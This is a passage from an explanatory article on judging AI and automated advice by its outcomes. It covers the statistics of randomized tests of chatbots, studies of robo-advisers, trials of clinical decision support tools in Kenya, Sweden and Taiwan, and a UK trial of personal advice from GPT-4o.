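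The largest companies have enough users for this. If 10% of those invited agree to take part and 60% of them answer the follow-up survey, the company has to invite 105,000 people per version to get the 6,300 responses needed to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. About 6% of the conversations in Anthropic's sample asked for personal guidance, and if the same share of users asked for it during the test, each version would need about 1.75 million users. The difference between two versions of one assistant may be smaller, perhaps 0.02 standard deviations, and then each would need about 11 million. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by 2025, so OpenAI could run even the larger test on less than 3% of them, while a startup with 200,000 users would have too few for either test.

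A test of two versions cannot show whether the assistant is better than nothing, or whether a year of updates has improved it. To measure the effect of a year of updates, a company can keep a small, randomly chosen holdout group on an old version while everyone else gets each new one. At the end of the year, the difference in outcomes between the groups is the combined effect of the updates. The company has to keep the old model running, though, and it should still give the holdout group urgent safety fixes, so the comparison leaves out the effect of those fixes.

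### Obstacles

A week is too short to learn whether a career move or a reconciliation worked out, and companies replace their models long before anyone could know. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and Meta deployed eight versions of its characters in roughly nine months. Moving everyone to newer versions before the follow-up survey doesn't bias the comparison if both groups get the same ones, but it makes the difference between the groups harder to detect. The result would also be about a model that nobody uses any more.

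Testing behaviors instead of models would make the results last longer. A company could randomly assign users either to a model that asks about their circumstances before recommending anything or to the same model answering straight away. If asking questions leads to better outcomes, the company can build that behavior into its next model. It would have to repeat the test occasionally, because a much more capable model might ask better questions or need fewer of them.

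People also use more than one assistant. If participants in both groups get half their advice from a rival product, the measured difference will be about half as large and the test will need four times as many people. This is a particular problem for a company that wants a holdout group with no AI. If it closed only its own assistant to some users, it would be comparing that assistant partly with its competitors' assistants. Zhao and colleagues blocked rival assistants too.

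The hardest obstacle may be commercial. A job seeker who gets excellent advice finds work and stops asking about job applications, which lowers measured engagement. Suppose a new version raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations after six months but lowers breadth by 3%. The company would see the drop in breadth within a week but the gain in well-being only after six months, and its competitors would be under no pressure to accept the same trade-off. Some companies might still choose the version with better advice, since people may stay loyal to an assistant that has helped them, but a one-week test can't measure that loyalty.

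Companies also have an incentive to publish only the flattering results. Anthropic has begun to give outsiders some access. In a 2026 pilot, it sampled conversations with its coding tool from before and after a model release so that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, could compare how people used the tool. Anthropic reviewed every result for quality and privacy before passing it on. The pilot had no control group and measured usage rather than outcomes, but the same arrangement could work for a randomized test. The company would register the test with the outside team before starting, and the team would hold the follow-up answers and the list of which users got which model version. The company then could not quietly drop a test that made its new model look bad.

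## Judging advice without random assignment: the record of robo-advisers

Companies began automating investment advice around 2008, long before they had chatbots to test. Researchers have rarely been able to assign this advice at random, so most of what they know comes from records of customers who chose to use it.

A robo-adviser is a service that builds and manages an investment portfolio with little or no help from a human adviser. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual process. A client fills in a questionnaire about their finances, goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk. An algorithm puts the client in a risk category, and each category has a model portfolio of funds. The software rebalances the portfolio when it drifts from its target. If the target is 60% stocks and a rising market pushes the share to 68%, the software sells stocks until the share is 60% again. Some American services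 also sell investments that have lost value so that clients can deduct the losses from their taxes. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) reports that robo-advisers managed nearly two trillion dollars in 2025.

Advice from robo-advisers looks like the easiest to judge by its outcomes, because the result is a number that changes every day and the company records it without surveying anyone.

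### Why returns take so long to judge

Investors can usually earn more on average by taking more risk, so a higher return doesn't show that the advice was better. One common way to adjust for risk is the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe asset) / standard deviation of returns.

Suppose safe savings pay 3%. Adviser A's clients earn 9% a year with a standard deviation of 15%, for a ratio of 0.40. Adviser B's clients earn 7% with a standard deviation of 8%, for a ratio of 0.50, so B did better for the risk it took. But if B charges a 1% fee that its published returns leave out, its true ratio is 0.375, which is lower than A's.

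Taxes complicate the comparison further, because two clients with the same portfolio can owe different amounts. Deducting a $1,000 loss might save a client $200 this year, but the client may owe more tax later, after selling the replacement investment. Counting the whole $200 as profit would overstate the benefit.

Even with perfect adjustments, returns are too noisy to reveal good advice quickly. Suppose an adviser truly adds 1% a year compared with a benchmark of equal risk, and its returns vary around the benchmark's with a standard deviation of 5% a year. The t-statistic is the average gain divided by its standard error, and a value of about 2 meets the usual 5% threshold. After T years the standard error is 5/√T, so the t-statistic we should expect is

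t = 1 / (5/√T) = √T / 5.

The expected t-statistic reaches 2 after 100 years, when the adviser would have about a 50% chance of a significant result. An 80% chance would take 196 years. Measuring returns monthly doesn't help, because there are twelve times as many observations but the gain in each month is smaller relative to that month's noise, and the two effects cancel out.

Adding clients or assigning them at random doesn't help much either, because clients who hold the same model portfolio share the same luck. A closer benchmark would help more. If the adviser's returns varied around it by only 1% a year, four years would be enough.

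Services that do badly may also close and disappear from the record. Suppose 100 robo-advisers have no skill at all, and their annual returns vary independently around the benchmark with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the worse half close after five years, the survivors will have beaten the benchmark by an average of about 1.8 percentage points a year. Anyone who looked only at services still in business would think that robo-advice worked.

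### Comparing people who chose to join

Customers choose whether to join a robo-adviser, which adds selection bias. They may join because they have inherited money, changed jobs, or seen the market rising.

The simplest remedy is to compare the same customers before and after they join. This removes the influence of anything about them that stays constant, such as temperament, but it is reliable only if nothing else changed at the same time. The invented returns below show how much a change in the market can affect the comparison.

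| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who joined | 4% | 10% | +6 points |
| People who did not join | 5% | 9% | +4 points |

In a before-and-after comparison, the adviser appears to add 6 percentage points to returns. Subtracting the 4-point rise among people who did not join leaves 2. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it assumes that both groups' returns would have changed by the same amount without the adviser. The remaining 2 points may still not come from better advice. If the adviser moved people from 50% to 70% in stocks in a year when stocks beat bonds by 10 points, the added risk would account for the whole gain.

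Researchers can match each person who joined the service with a similar person who did not. This works only if they have measured everything that affects both the decision to join and the outcome. They can also use staggered adoption, comparing people who have already joined with people who will join later. These groups probably have more in common, since both eventually wanted the service. But the comparison can mislead if the timing of joining was related to changes in people's finances or plans.

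A German bank's marketing provided a partial check on that last assumption. *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior* (Loos, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studied 11,145 clients who joined the bank's robo-adviser, of whom 4,488 were already customers. After joining, clients increased the share of their portfolios in risky assets by 9.5 percentage points, from 44.6%, and the share in index funds by 20.6 points. The data included clients who later left the bank.

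The bank had contacted clients about the service at randomly chosen times. The changes were larger among clients who joined after the bank contacted them than among those who joined without being prompted. The reverse would be expected if people mostly joined because they had already decided to invest differently. Loos and colleagues call this limited evidence, since people who got the marketing still chose whether to join. The bank had also left about 7,000 randomly chosen clients out of its campaigns, and comparing them with everyone it contacted would be a proper randomized test of the offer. Loos and colleagues plan to make this comparison in future work.

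*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) used a different comparison group. Employees in France with workplace savings plans could sign up for a robo-adviser that recommended a portfolio and emailed them when their investments drifted too far from it. About 14,600 signed up, while 175,000 began the process but did not subscribe. The 175,000 "robo-curious" employees are a better comparison than people who showed no interest, but they may have stopped because they disliked what the adviser recommended.

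After signing up, investors earned about 2.6 percentage points more a year, net of fees. Bianchi and Brière attribute the increase to greater exposure to standard risk factors, which are risks that usually earn investors higher returns. The robo-adviser may therefore have helped people mainly by leading them to take more risk. That could be good advice for employees saving for retirement, who held only 22% of their portfolios in stocks on average. But they might have been worse off if the market had fallen over those years. Brière worked for Amundi, the asset manager that supplied the data.

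### Who gained in India and at Vanguard

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) examines a tool that an Indian brokerage offered its clients for choosing individual stocks. The tool used three years of past prices to find the mix with the highest estimated Sharpe ratio, drawing on stocks the client already owned and up to 15 others. Clients could then make all the recommended trades with one click.

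Users had about two and a half times as much money invested as non-users, and the stocks they bought did better, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. D'Acunto and colleagues first compared each user's portfolio in the month before and the month after they used the tool. On average, returns relative to the market rose by 0.5 percentage points.

Investors who had owned only one or two stocks benefited most. They roughly doubled the number they held, and their portfolios became less volatile. Investors who had owned more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer. They also traded more and paid higher fees, but their returns did not improve.

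Clients might have started using the tool just when they had decided to trade differently, so D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the brokerage's human advisers phoned clients to promote it. They compared clients who answered and used the tool with clients who did not pick up. The users gained 3.1 percentage points relative to the others in a single month, about six times the earlier estimate, with no detectable change in volatility.

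That gain is too large to take at face value, since it would add up to about 37 points over a year. D'Acunto and colleagues note that the tool probably favored stocks that had recently risen, and such stocks may have done well in the months they studied. The comparison also has selection bias, because the advised group included only people who agreed to use the tool, while the group that missed the call included people who would have refused. It would have been fairer to compare everyone who answered the call with everyone who missed it, then adjust for uptake, although people who answer the phone may also differ from those who don't.

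The evidence on how people traded is stronger. Investors tend to sell stocks that have gained value more readily than stocks that have lost it (the disposition effect). The gap between the two selling rates was about 2 percentage points before people used the tool and shrank by about 30% afterwards. The phone-call comparison showed a similar drop. Some of the drop may be automatic, because the tool's recommended trades don't follow this habit, but the result depends much less on what the market did that month.

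Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, which had $120 billion under management, worked very differently. Customers got a financial plan and a human adviser explained it to them. If they approved it, the service traded for them and rebalanced every quarter. Rossi, in *Robo-advising*, summarizes a study he did with Utkus that tracked customers from five months before they joined to 35 months after. In simplified form, their equation is

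Sharpe ratio of customer i in month t = αᵢ + βₜ + γⱼ + chance.

Here αᵢ covers what stays constant about customer i, βₜ covers what happened to everyone in month t, and γⱼ is the change associated with being j months from joining. If γ were already rising before people joined, something other than the adviser would probably be responsible. The equation also assumes that each month's market affects everyone's Sharpe ratio equally, which is doubtful when some people hold mostly stocks and others mostly cash.

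Vanguard's customers moved heavily into index funds and international investments, and even those who were already diversified had much better risk-adjusted performance. In India, diversified investors gained nothing. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Rossi and Utkus as finding still larger gains among less diversified investors, so both services may have helped that group most. The difference for diversified investors probably comes from the advice. Vanguard's service addressed high fund fees and the risk of having all one's money in one country, while the Indian tool only rearranged stocks. People who own many stocks can still have both problems. Rossi also reports that many customers left the service, so the later estimates may depend on the more satisfied customers who stayed.

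### The cost of Schwab's cash

An evaluator can sometimes find a problem by checking what a portfolio holds, without waiting for its returns. Charles Schwab advertised its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, as having no advisory or hidden fees. InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022) reports that from 2015 to 2018 the robo-adviser's portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of clients' money in cash. Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

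Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the company's own data showed that under most market conditions clients would make less money for the same risk because of the cash. Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings.

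Suppose a portfolio holds 15% cash, and the cash earns 1 percentage point less than an equally safe investment would. This costs the client 0.15 percentage points a year, which anyone can calculate from the share of cash and the two interest rates. If the portfolio's returns varied around a benchmark by 5% a year, as in the earlier example, it would take more than 4,000 years for the loss to produce a t-statistic of 2.

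Inspection has limits, though. Every client could see the cash in their portfolios, but holding some cash can be sensible, and the SEC's case drew on internal analyses that outsiders did not have. Inspection also works unusually well for investments because a fee or a poor interest rate is a definite loss. Few of the losses from following a chatbot's advice to change careers would be as easy to calculate.

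### Experiments and language models

Researchers can remove the effect of market luck by using hypothetical assets. Lambrecht and colleagues recruited 1,000 people in Britain and invited them to invest £50 of experimental wealth over ten weeks. They randomly assigned people to invest alone, to get a robo-adviser's recommendations, or to have the robo-adviser carry out its recommendations unless they overruled it. Because the assets were hypothetical, the researchers knew the true odds and could judge each portfolio by those odds instead of by how it happened to perform.

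By this measure, people whose robo-adviser acted automatically were better off than those investing alone by the equivalent of almost £7.50. In the last week, about 38% of people investing alone held only cash, compared with 25% of those who got recommendations and 0.4% of those whose robo-adviser acted for them. However, the robo-adviser was designed to make the best choice for each person given the true odds, which a real adviser has to estimate from past data.

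Choi and colleagues tested advice from language models in a similar way. In 2024 they asked 400 South Korean employees to invest a hypothetical pension, then randomly showed them either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a more cautious one from GPT-4o, and let them revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in their final choices.

People who saw the aggressive portfolio took more risk and had higher expected returns, but the two groups' Sharpe ratios did not detectably differ. If researchers had judged the advice by actual returns, the aggressive version would probably have looked better in a rising market and worse in a falling one.

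Other researchers have tested the models' stock picks without tracking any investors. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) of Spain's securities regulator asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 stocks in Spain's main index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. For each model, they built a portfolio that bet on the five highest-scoring stocks and against the five lowest. They conclude that the models can beat the market when people guide them and correct their mistakes, but that errors such as outdated figures make their recommendations unreliable without supervision.

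Ten months is a short test. Even if the portfolios' returns had varied around the index's by only 5% a year, a model would have had to beat the index by about 11 percentage points a year to reach a t-statistic of 2. Portfolios of ten stocks usually vary by much more than 5%. Betting against as many stocks as one buys also removes much of the market's risk, so the portfolios and the index did not carry equal risk.

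Investors seem to use these models when they trade. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao which found that trading volume drops markedly when ChatGPT goes down. Outages come close to random assignment because investors don't choose when they happen. Researchers could also use outages to check whether people trade better or worse without it, but an outage is too short to show whether ChatGPT's advice makes people richer.

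New services could test their advice better from the start. *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the finance app M1 launched an AI adviser in October 2026 with no human advisers and no advisory fee through 2027. If M1 offered it first to a random half of interested customers, it could learn within a year whether those customers diversified more and paid less in fund fees than the rest. Schwab's robo-adviser charged no advisory fee either, so an evaluator should also check how M1 makes money from the portfolios it recommends.

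## From better clinical decisions to better health: trials of decision support

Researchers have rarely managed to assign robo-advice at random, but they have run more than a hundred controlled trials of clinical decision support, which is software that advises doctors and nurses. It reads a patient's electronic record and shows advice while the clinician is writing a note or ordering a drug. Older systems follow fixed rules, such as warning a doctor who prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient. Newer ones may use machine learning to estimate the patient's risk of death or a language model to comment on the clinician's notes.

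Many of these trials measured what clinicians did, and some also measured what happened to patients. Decisions have usually improved more than health has.

### Where the benefit gets lost

In the invented example below, a tool improves 50 decisions but prevents only two bad outcomes. Each row counts people from the row above.

| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Seen at the clinic | 1,000 |
| Clinician makes a mistake that the tool points out | 100 |
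| Clinician corrects the mistake | 50 |
| Patient would not have recovered anyway | 5 |
| Patient can get the right treatment | 4 |
| Treatment works | 2 |

Here clinicians ignore half of the tool's corrections, but in practice they may ignore more. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) found an average uptake of 34.2%, though only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies had reported uptake. Clinicians who see too many unhelpful warnings may stop reading them, a problem called alert fatigue.

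Better clinical decisions don't always lead to better health, mainly because many patients would have recovered anyway. Someone with a cold will usually get better whether or not the doctor prescribes an antibiotic. Not prescribing one saves money and avoids side effects, but it won't change how many people recover. Other patients get the right diagnosis but can't afford the drug, or live too far from a hospital that offers the operation they need.

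Serious outcomes are also rare in ordinary clinics. If 20 of the 1,000 patients would have had a bad outcome without the tool, 18 would have one with it. A trial would need about 73,000 patients per group to detect that difference, but only about 1,500 per group to detect a rise in good decisions from 40% to 45%.

### What earlier systems achieved

The invented figures resemble the results of real trials. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients. Decision support raised the share of patients who got the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, from a typical 39%. Thirty of the trials also reported yes-or-no clinical results, such as whether patients had their blood pressure under control or avoided a blood clot. The median improvement in these results was 0.3 percentage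 points.

A quarter of the trials improved care by 10 percentage points or more, and one improved it by 62. Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of this variation. Tools that made clinicians give a reason for rejecting advice improved care somewhat more, but nobody had randomly assigned which trials used that feature.

An older review, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, found a similar gap. Decision support improved care in 25 of the 48 trials that measured it, and patient outcomes in 11 of the 36 that measured them. Most of these outcomes were surrogates, so even fewer trials had shown that people lived longer or felt better.

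Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, can change practice without saving lives. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. With alerts, doctors consulted kidney specialists more often and patients took fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers after the injury. The injury was also less likely to get worse, but patients were no less likely to die.

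The kidney studies also show why random assignment matters. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten nonrandomized studies reported better patient outcomes, but the results of three randomized trials were less favorable. One of those trials found that death rates in nonteaching hospitals were higher with alerts.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

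Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior doctor to consult. As an officer types, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool then shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one. The officer can accept or ignore the advice.

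Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow box prompting her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed it without the tool. The tool probably helped this boy a great deal, but we can't tell from one case how often it helps or whether it harms other patients.

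*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomized trial in which 52 clinical officers were assigned to use the tool and 51 to work without it.

Between April and July 2025 the trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Two doctors from an independent panel, who also did not know the patient's group, reviewed each possible failure.

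Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the language model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 favors the model. The raw rates slightly favor working without the model and the adjusted estimate favors using it, but neither difference is statistically significant.

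### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The two figures can point in opposite directions if the groups are unevenly spread over clinics with different failure rates, as they were in this trial. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. With only about six officers per clinic, chance can easily put most of a clinic's officers, or its busiest ones, in the same group.

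The invented figures below show how this could reverse a result.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 failures in 1,000 (4.0%) | 20 in 400 (5.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 failures in 200 (1.0%) | 10 in 800 (1.25%) |
| Both clinics | 42 failures in 1,200 (3.5%) | 30 in 1,200 (2.5%) |

In this example of Simpson's paradox, the tool lowers failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients attend the clinic that treats sicker people.

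The remedy is to compare patients within the same clinic and then combine the comparisons. Agweyu and colleagues used a model that does roughly this:

log odds of failure = a + b × AI + clinic effect + officer effect.

The variable AI is 1 for patients whose officer had the tool and 0 for the others. The clinic and officer effects allow some clinics and officers to have more failures than others, regardless of group. The odds ratio, e raised to the power b, would be about 1.08 without adjustment and is 0.77 with it.

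The adjusted figure is the better estimate because the tool could not have affected which clinic a patient attended. But the model had to separate the tool's effect from differences between 16 clinics and 103 officers using only 196 failures. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

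The number of treatment failures did not decrease. After adjustment, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower, which Michigan Public reports as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

The trial's results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so they do not show that the tool is useless. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was a lot to expect from advice that officers could ignore. Detecting a 23% reduction in the odds of failure would take about 40,000 patients, allowing for similarity between patients of the same officer.

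### Better notes and equally satisfied patients

The same trial found clear improvements in the officers' written work, and by that measure the tool was a success. The panel graded notes from 2,000 visits. When officers had the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for diagnoses and 1.71 times as high for treatment plans.

However, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care. The researchers found little change in the specific actions they checked. Officers with the tool were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly or start treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the language model cost, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

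Officers also often did not fully follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and considered about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of these decisions were not clinically justified.

Following the tool's advice more often would not always help. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 visits from 2024, when the clinics had an earlier version of the tool. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and the final notes included that advice in 67 of them. It also fully removed a risk from the officer's original notes in 118 visits. A trial of patient outcomes is useful here because it measures the combined effect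 of the benefits and harms, which counting good and bad suggestions cannot do.

Among the 826 patients who completed a survey, the median satisfaction score was 4 out of 5 in both groups. These scores are weak evidence of the quality of the advice, since patients never saw the tool and most could not tell whether a diagnosis was right.

Hospital stays and deaths would be more convincing outcomes than treatment failure, but only 17 patients in the group without the tool and 14 in the group with it were hospitalized or died. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public it would take about 139,000. The team decided not to extend the trial.

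A longer follow-up might also have found benefits that could not be seen within 14 days. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home, he might have seemed fine two weeks later. Researchers could evaluate a tool for heart defects by counting heart defects, but AI Consult covers conditions ranging from rashes to malaria. Agweyu and colleagues say it remains unclear what the main outcome should be for such a general tool.

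### Finding more cancers at screening

A Swedish trial had ten times as many participants and a narrower task, but it too found a clearer improvement in an early measure than in the outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women. In one group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

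Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without (its sensitivity), with the same rate of false alarms. The primary outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

Sensitivity is

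cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

With about 53,000 women per group, the published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Interval cancers, which appeared in the two years after screening, numbered about 82 with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but reduced interval cancers by only 11. Even if interval cancers had not fallen at all, sensitivity would have risen to 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity came from finding cancers that would probably not have appeared before the next screening.

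Finding those cancers early may still save lives, since some would have been larger by the next mammogram. Others might never have caused trouble, and treating them would only do harm. The trial can't yet show how many are of each kind. Fewer interval cancers were invasive with AI (75 compared with 89), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report this only as a descriptive result.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, which is too strong. The trial aimed to show that AI was not much worse than two radiologists, meaning that it did not raise interval cancers by more than 20%. It succeeded, because the upper limit was 18%. Since AI also reduced the radiologists' workload, a health service could reasonably adopt it without proof of fewer interval cancers.

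### Heart alerts that reduced deaths

Advice to clinicians can improve outcomes. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that read electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) from 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. For a randomly chosen group of these patients, the AI warned the physician if the tracing suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients.

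Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 randomized trials of medical AI published before it had used deaths as the primary outcome.

Several things may explain why this advice worked. The patients were already in the hospital, so their doctors could act at once, and those with high-risk tracings received more intensive care when the AI flagged them. Deaths fell mainly among these patients, as we would expect if the alerts caused the reduction. Deaths were also common enough to study, whereas only six people died during the Kenyan trial.

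The result still needs repeating. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' rates of death over time, was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99, so the true benefit could be tiny. Among patients with high-risk tracings, deaths from heart problems fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but this drop is probably exaggerated because it is based on few deaths. Lin and colleagues do not fully know which changes in care saved lives.

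A similar trial improved diagnosis but did not change death rates. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested an AI used to screen for hearts that pump weakly. Doctors who got the AI's report newly diagnosed more patients with the condition than doctors who did not, even though about 17% of patients in each group had an ultrasound scan of the heart. The report probably helped doctors choose whom to scan.

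*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI tools for clinicians. In the eight that involved real patients, care generally improved. In the ninth, 50 physicians worked through standardized cases, and a language model did not improve their diagnostic reasoning. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those did not assign the tool at random, and the fourth found the benefit mainly in a high-risk group.

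### When the public asks the chatbot

Most people who consult a chatbot about their symptoms lack a clinician's training to question its advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Oxford study of medical scenarios. Its 1,298 British participants said what might be wrong and chose among five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual method, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

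The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenarios directly. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in about 66% to 73% of cases. Participants then named one in fewer than 34.5% of their own answers. The control group had 1.76 times these participants' odds of naming a relevant condition. All the groups were about equally likely to choose the right response, and most answers were wrong.

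Information got lost in both directions between participants and the models. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important details. The models also offered several possible conditions, most of them wrong, and participants were not good at picking the right ones. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

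Bean and colleagues also found that neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real people would do, so newer models' higher scores on such tests would not prove that the problem is gone.

The study measured decisions rather than health outcomes because nobody in it was ill. Someone who chose to rest when reading about a sudden, terrible headache might call an ambulance if they actually had one. Others might know they should call and still put it off. The scoring also treated all wrong answers alike, although seeing a doctor about a cold wastes an appointment and staying at home with a brain bleed can be fatal. To measure outcomes, researchers would have to follow people with real symptoms and record who recovered, who went to the hospital and who got there too late.

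### When better decisions are enough

Measuring health every time would be wasteful if earlier trials have already proved that the recommended care works. Kwan and colleagues make this case for vaccinations and well-supported cancer screening, where even a small rise in uptake can help a large population. Researchers can then estimate the benefit without measuring it:

improvement in health = rise in the share of people who get the care × average benefit to each of them.

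In 12 of the pooled trials, decision support raised vaccination by 5.9 percentage points. Suppose good trials have shown that a vaccine cuts the risk of serious illness from 3% to 1%. Decision support would then lower patients' average risk by 0.059 × 2, or about 0.12 percentage points, which is 1.2 fewer serious illnesses per 1,000 patients. If 40% of patients would have had the vaccine anyway, a trial would need more than 200,000 people per group to confirm this directly, so it is sensible to count vaccinations instead.

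This works only if the extra people who get the care benefit about as much as those in the earlier trials. That is plausible for a vaccine but less certain for mammography, because the extra cancers AI finds may be less dangerous than those radiologists already found. The tool also must not make other care worse, for example by adding so many reminders that doctors overlook a serious warning.

A process measure, such as the share of patients who get a treatment, can miss benefits too. *Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care* describes a trial of 19,785 hospital patients in which AI alerts cut blood clots by 46%, although the share of patients who got preventive treatment did not rise. The alerts seem to have changed the kind and intensity of the treatment.

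Better ratings for the Kenyan tool's diagnoses are much weaker evidence of better health than vaccinations are. No earlier trial has established how many treatment failures a better-rated diagnosis prevents, and the rating covers everything from a cold to a heart defect. Evaluators could judge such a tool's vaccine reminders by counting vaccinations, but they would need to follow patients to find out whether its diagnoses make people healthier.

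## What trials of chatbot advice have found

In the Kenyan clinics, trained officers could check the language model's advice before it reached a patient. People who ask a chatbot about their own lives have to judge the advice themselves, and few trials have tracked how they fared. The most direct evidence comes from a British trial of personal advice and a Kenyan trial of business advice. Neither found a clear benefit on average, though the business advice may have helped some owners and harmed others.

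### One conversation about a personal problem

Luettgau and colleagues ran the UK AI Security Institute's trial of 2,302 adults in July 2025. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with OpenAI's May 2024 release of GPT-4o.

The researchers varied whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific steps instead of general advice, and whether they included the participant's questionnaire answers and other personal details. This produced eight advice groups, one for each combination. A ninth group, the control, talked to the chatbot about hobbies and interests.

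Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered a follow-up survey, with no detectable difference in dropout between groups. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, where the chatbot made suggestions about hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed them. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

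The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored slightly worse than the control group, by 0.09 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15), perhaps because talking about a hobby is more pleasant than talking about a problem. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04).

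Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation close to 1. If this one does, the advice was at most about 0.04 standard deviations better than a chat about hobbies, an unusually precise null result.

Because an average can hide harm to some people, Luettgau and colleagues also counted participants whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had clearly worsened or had crossed the threshold that suggests a clinical problem. The rates were similar in every group, at about 6% to 8%.

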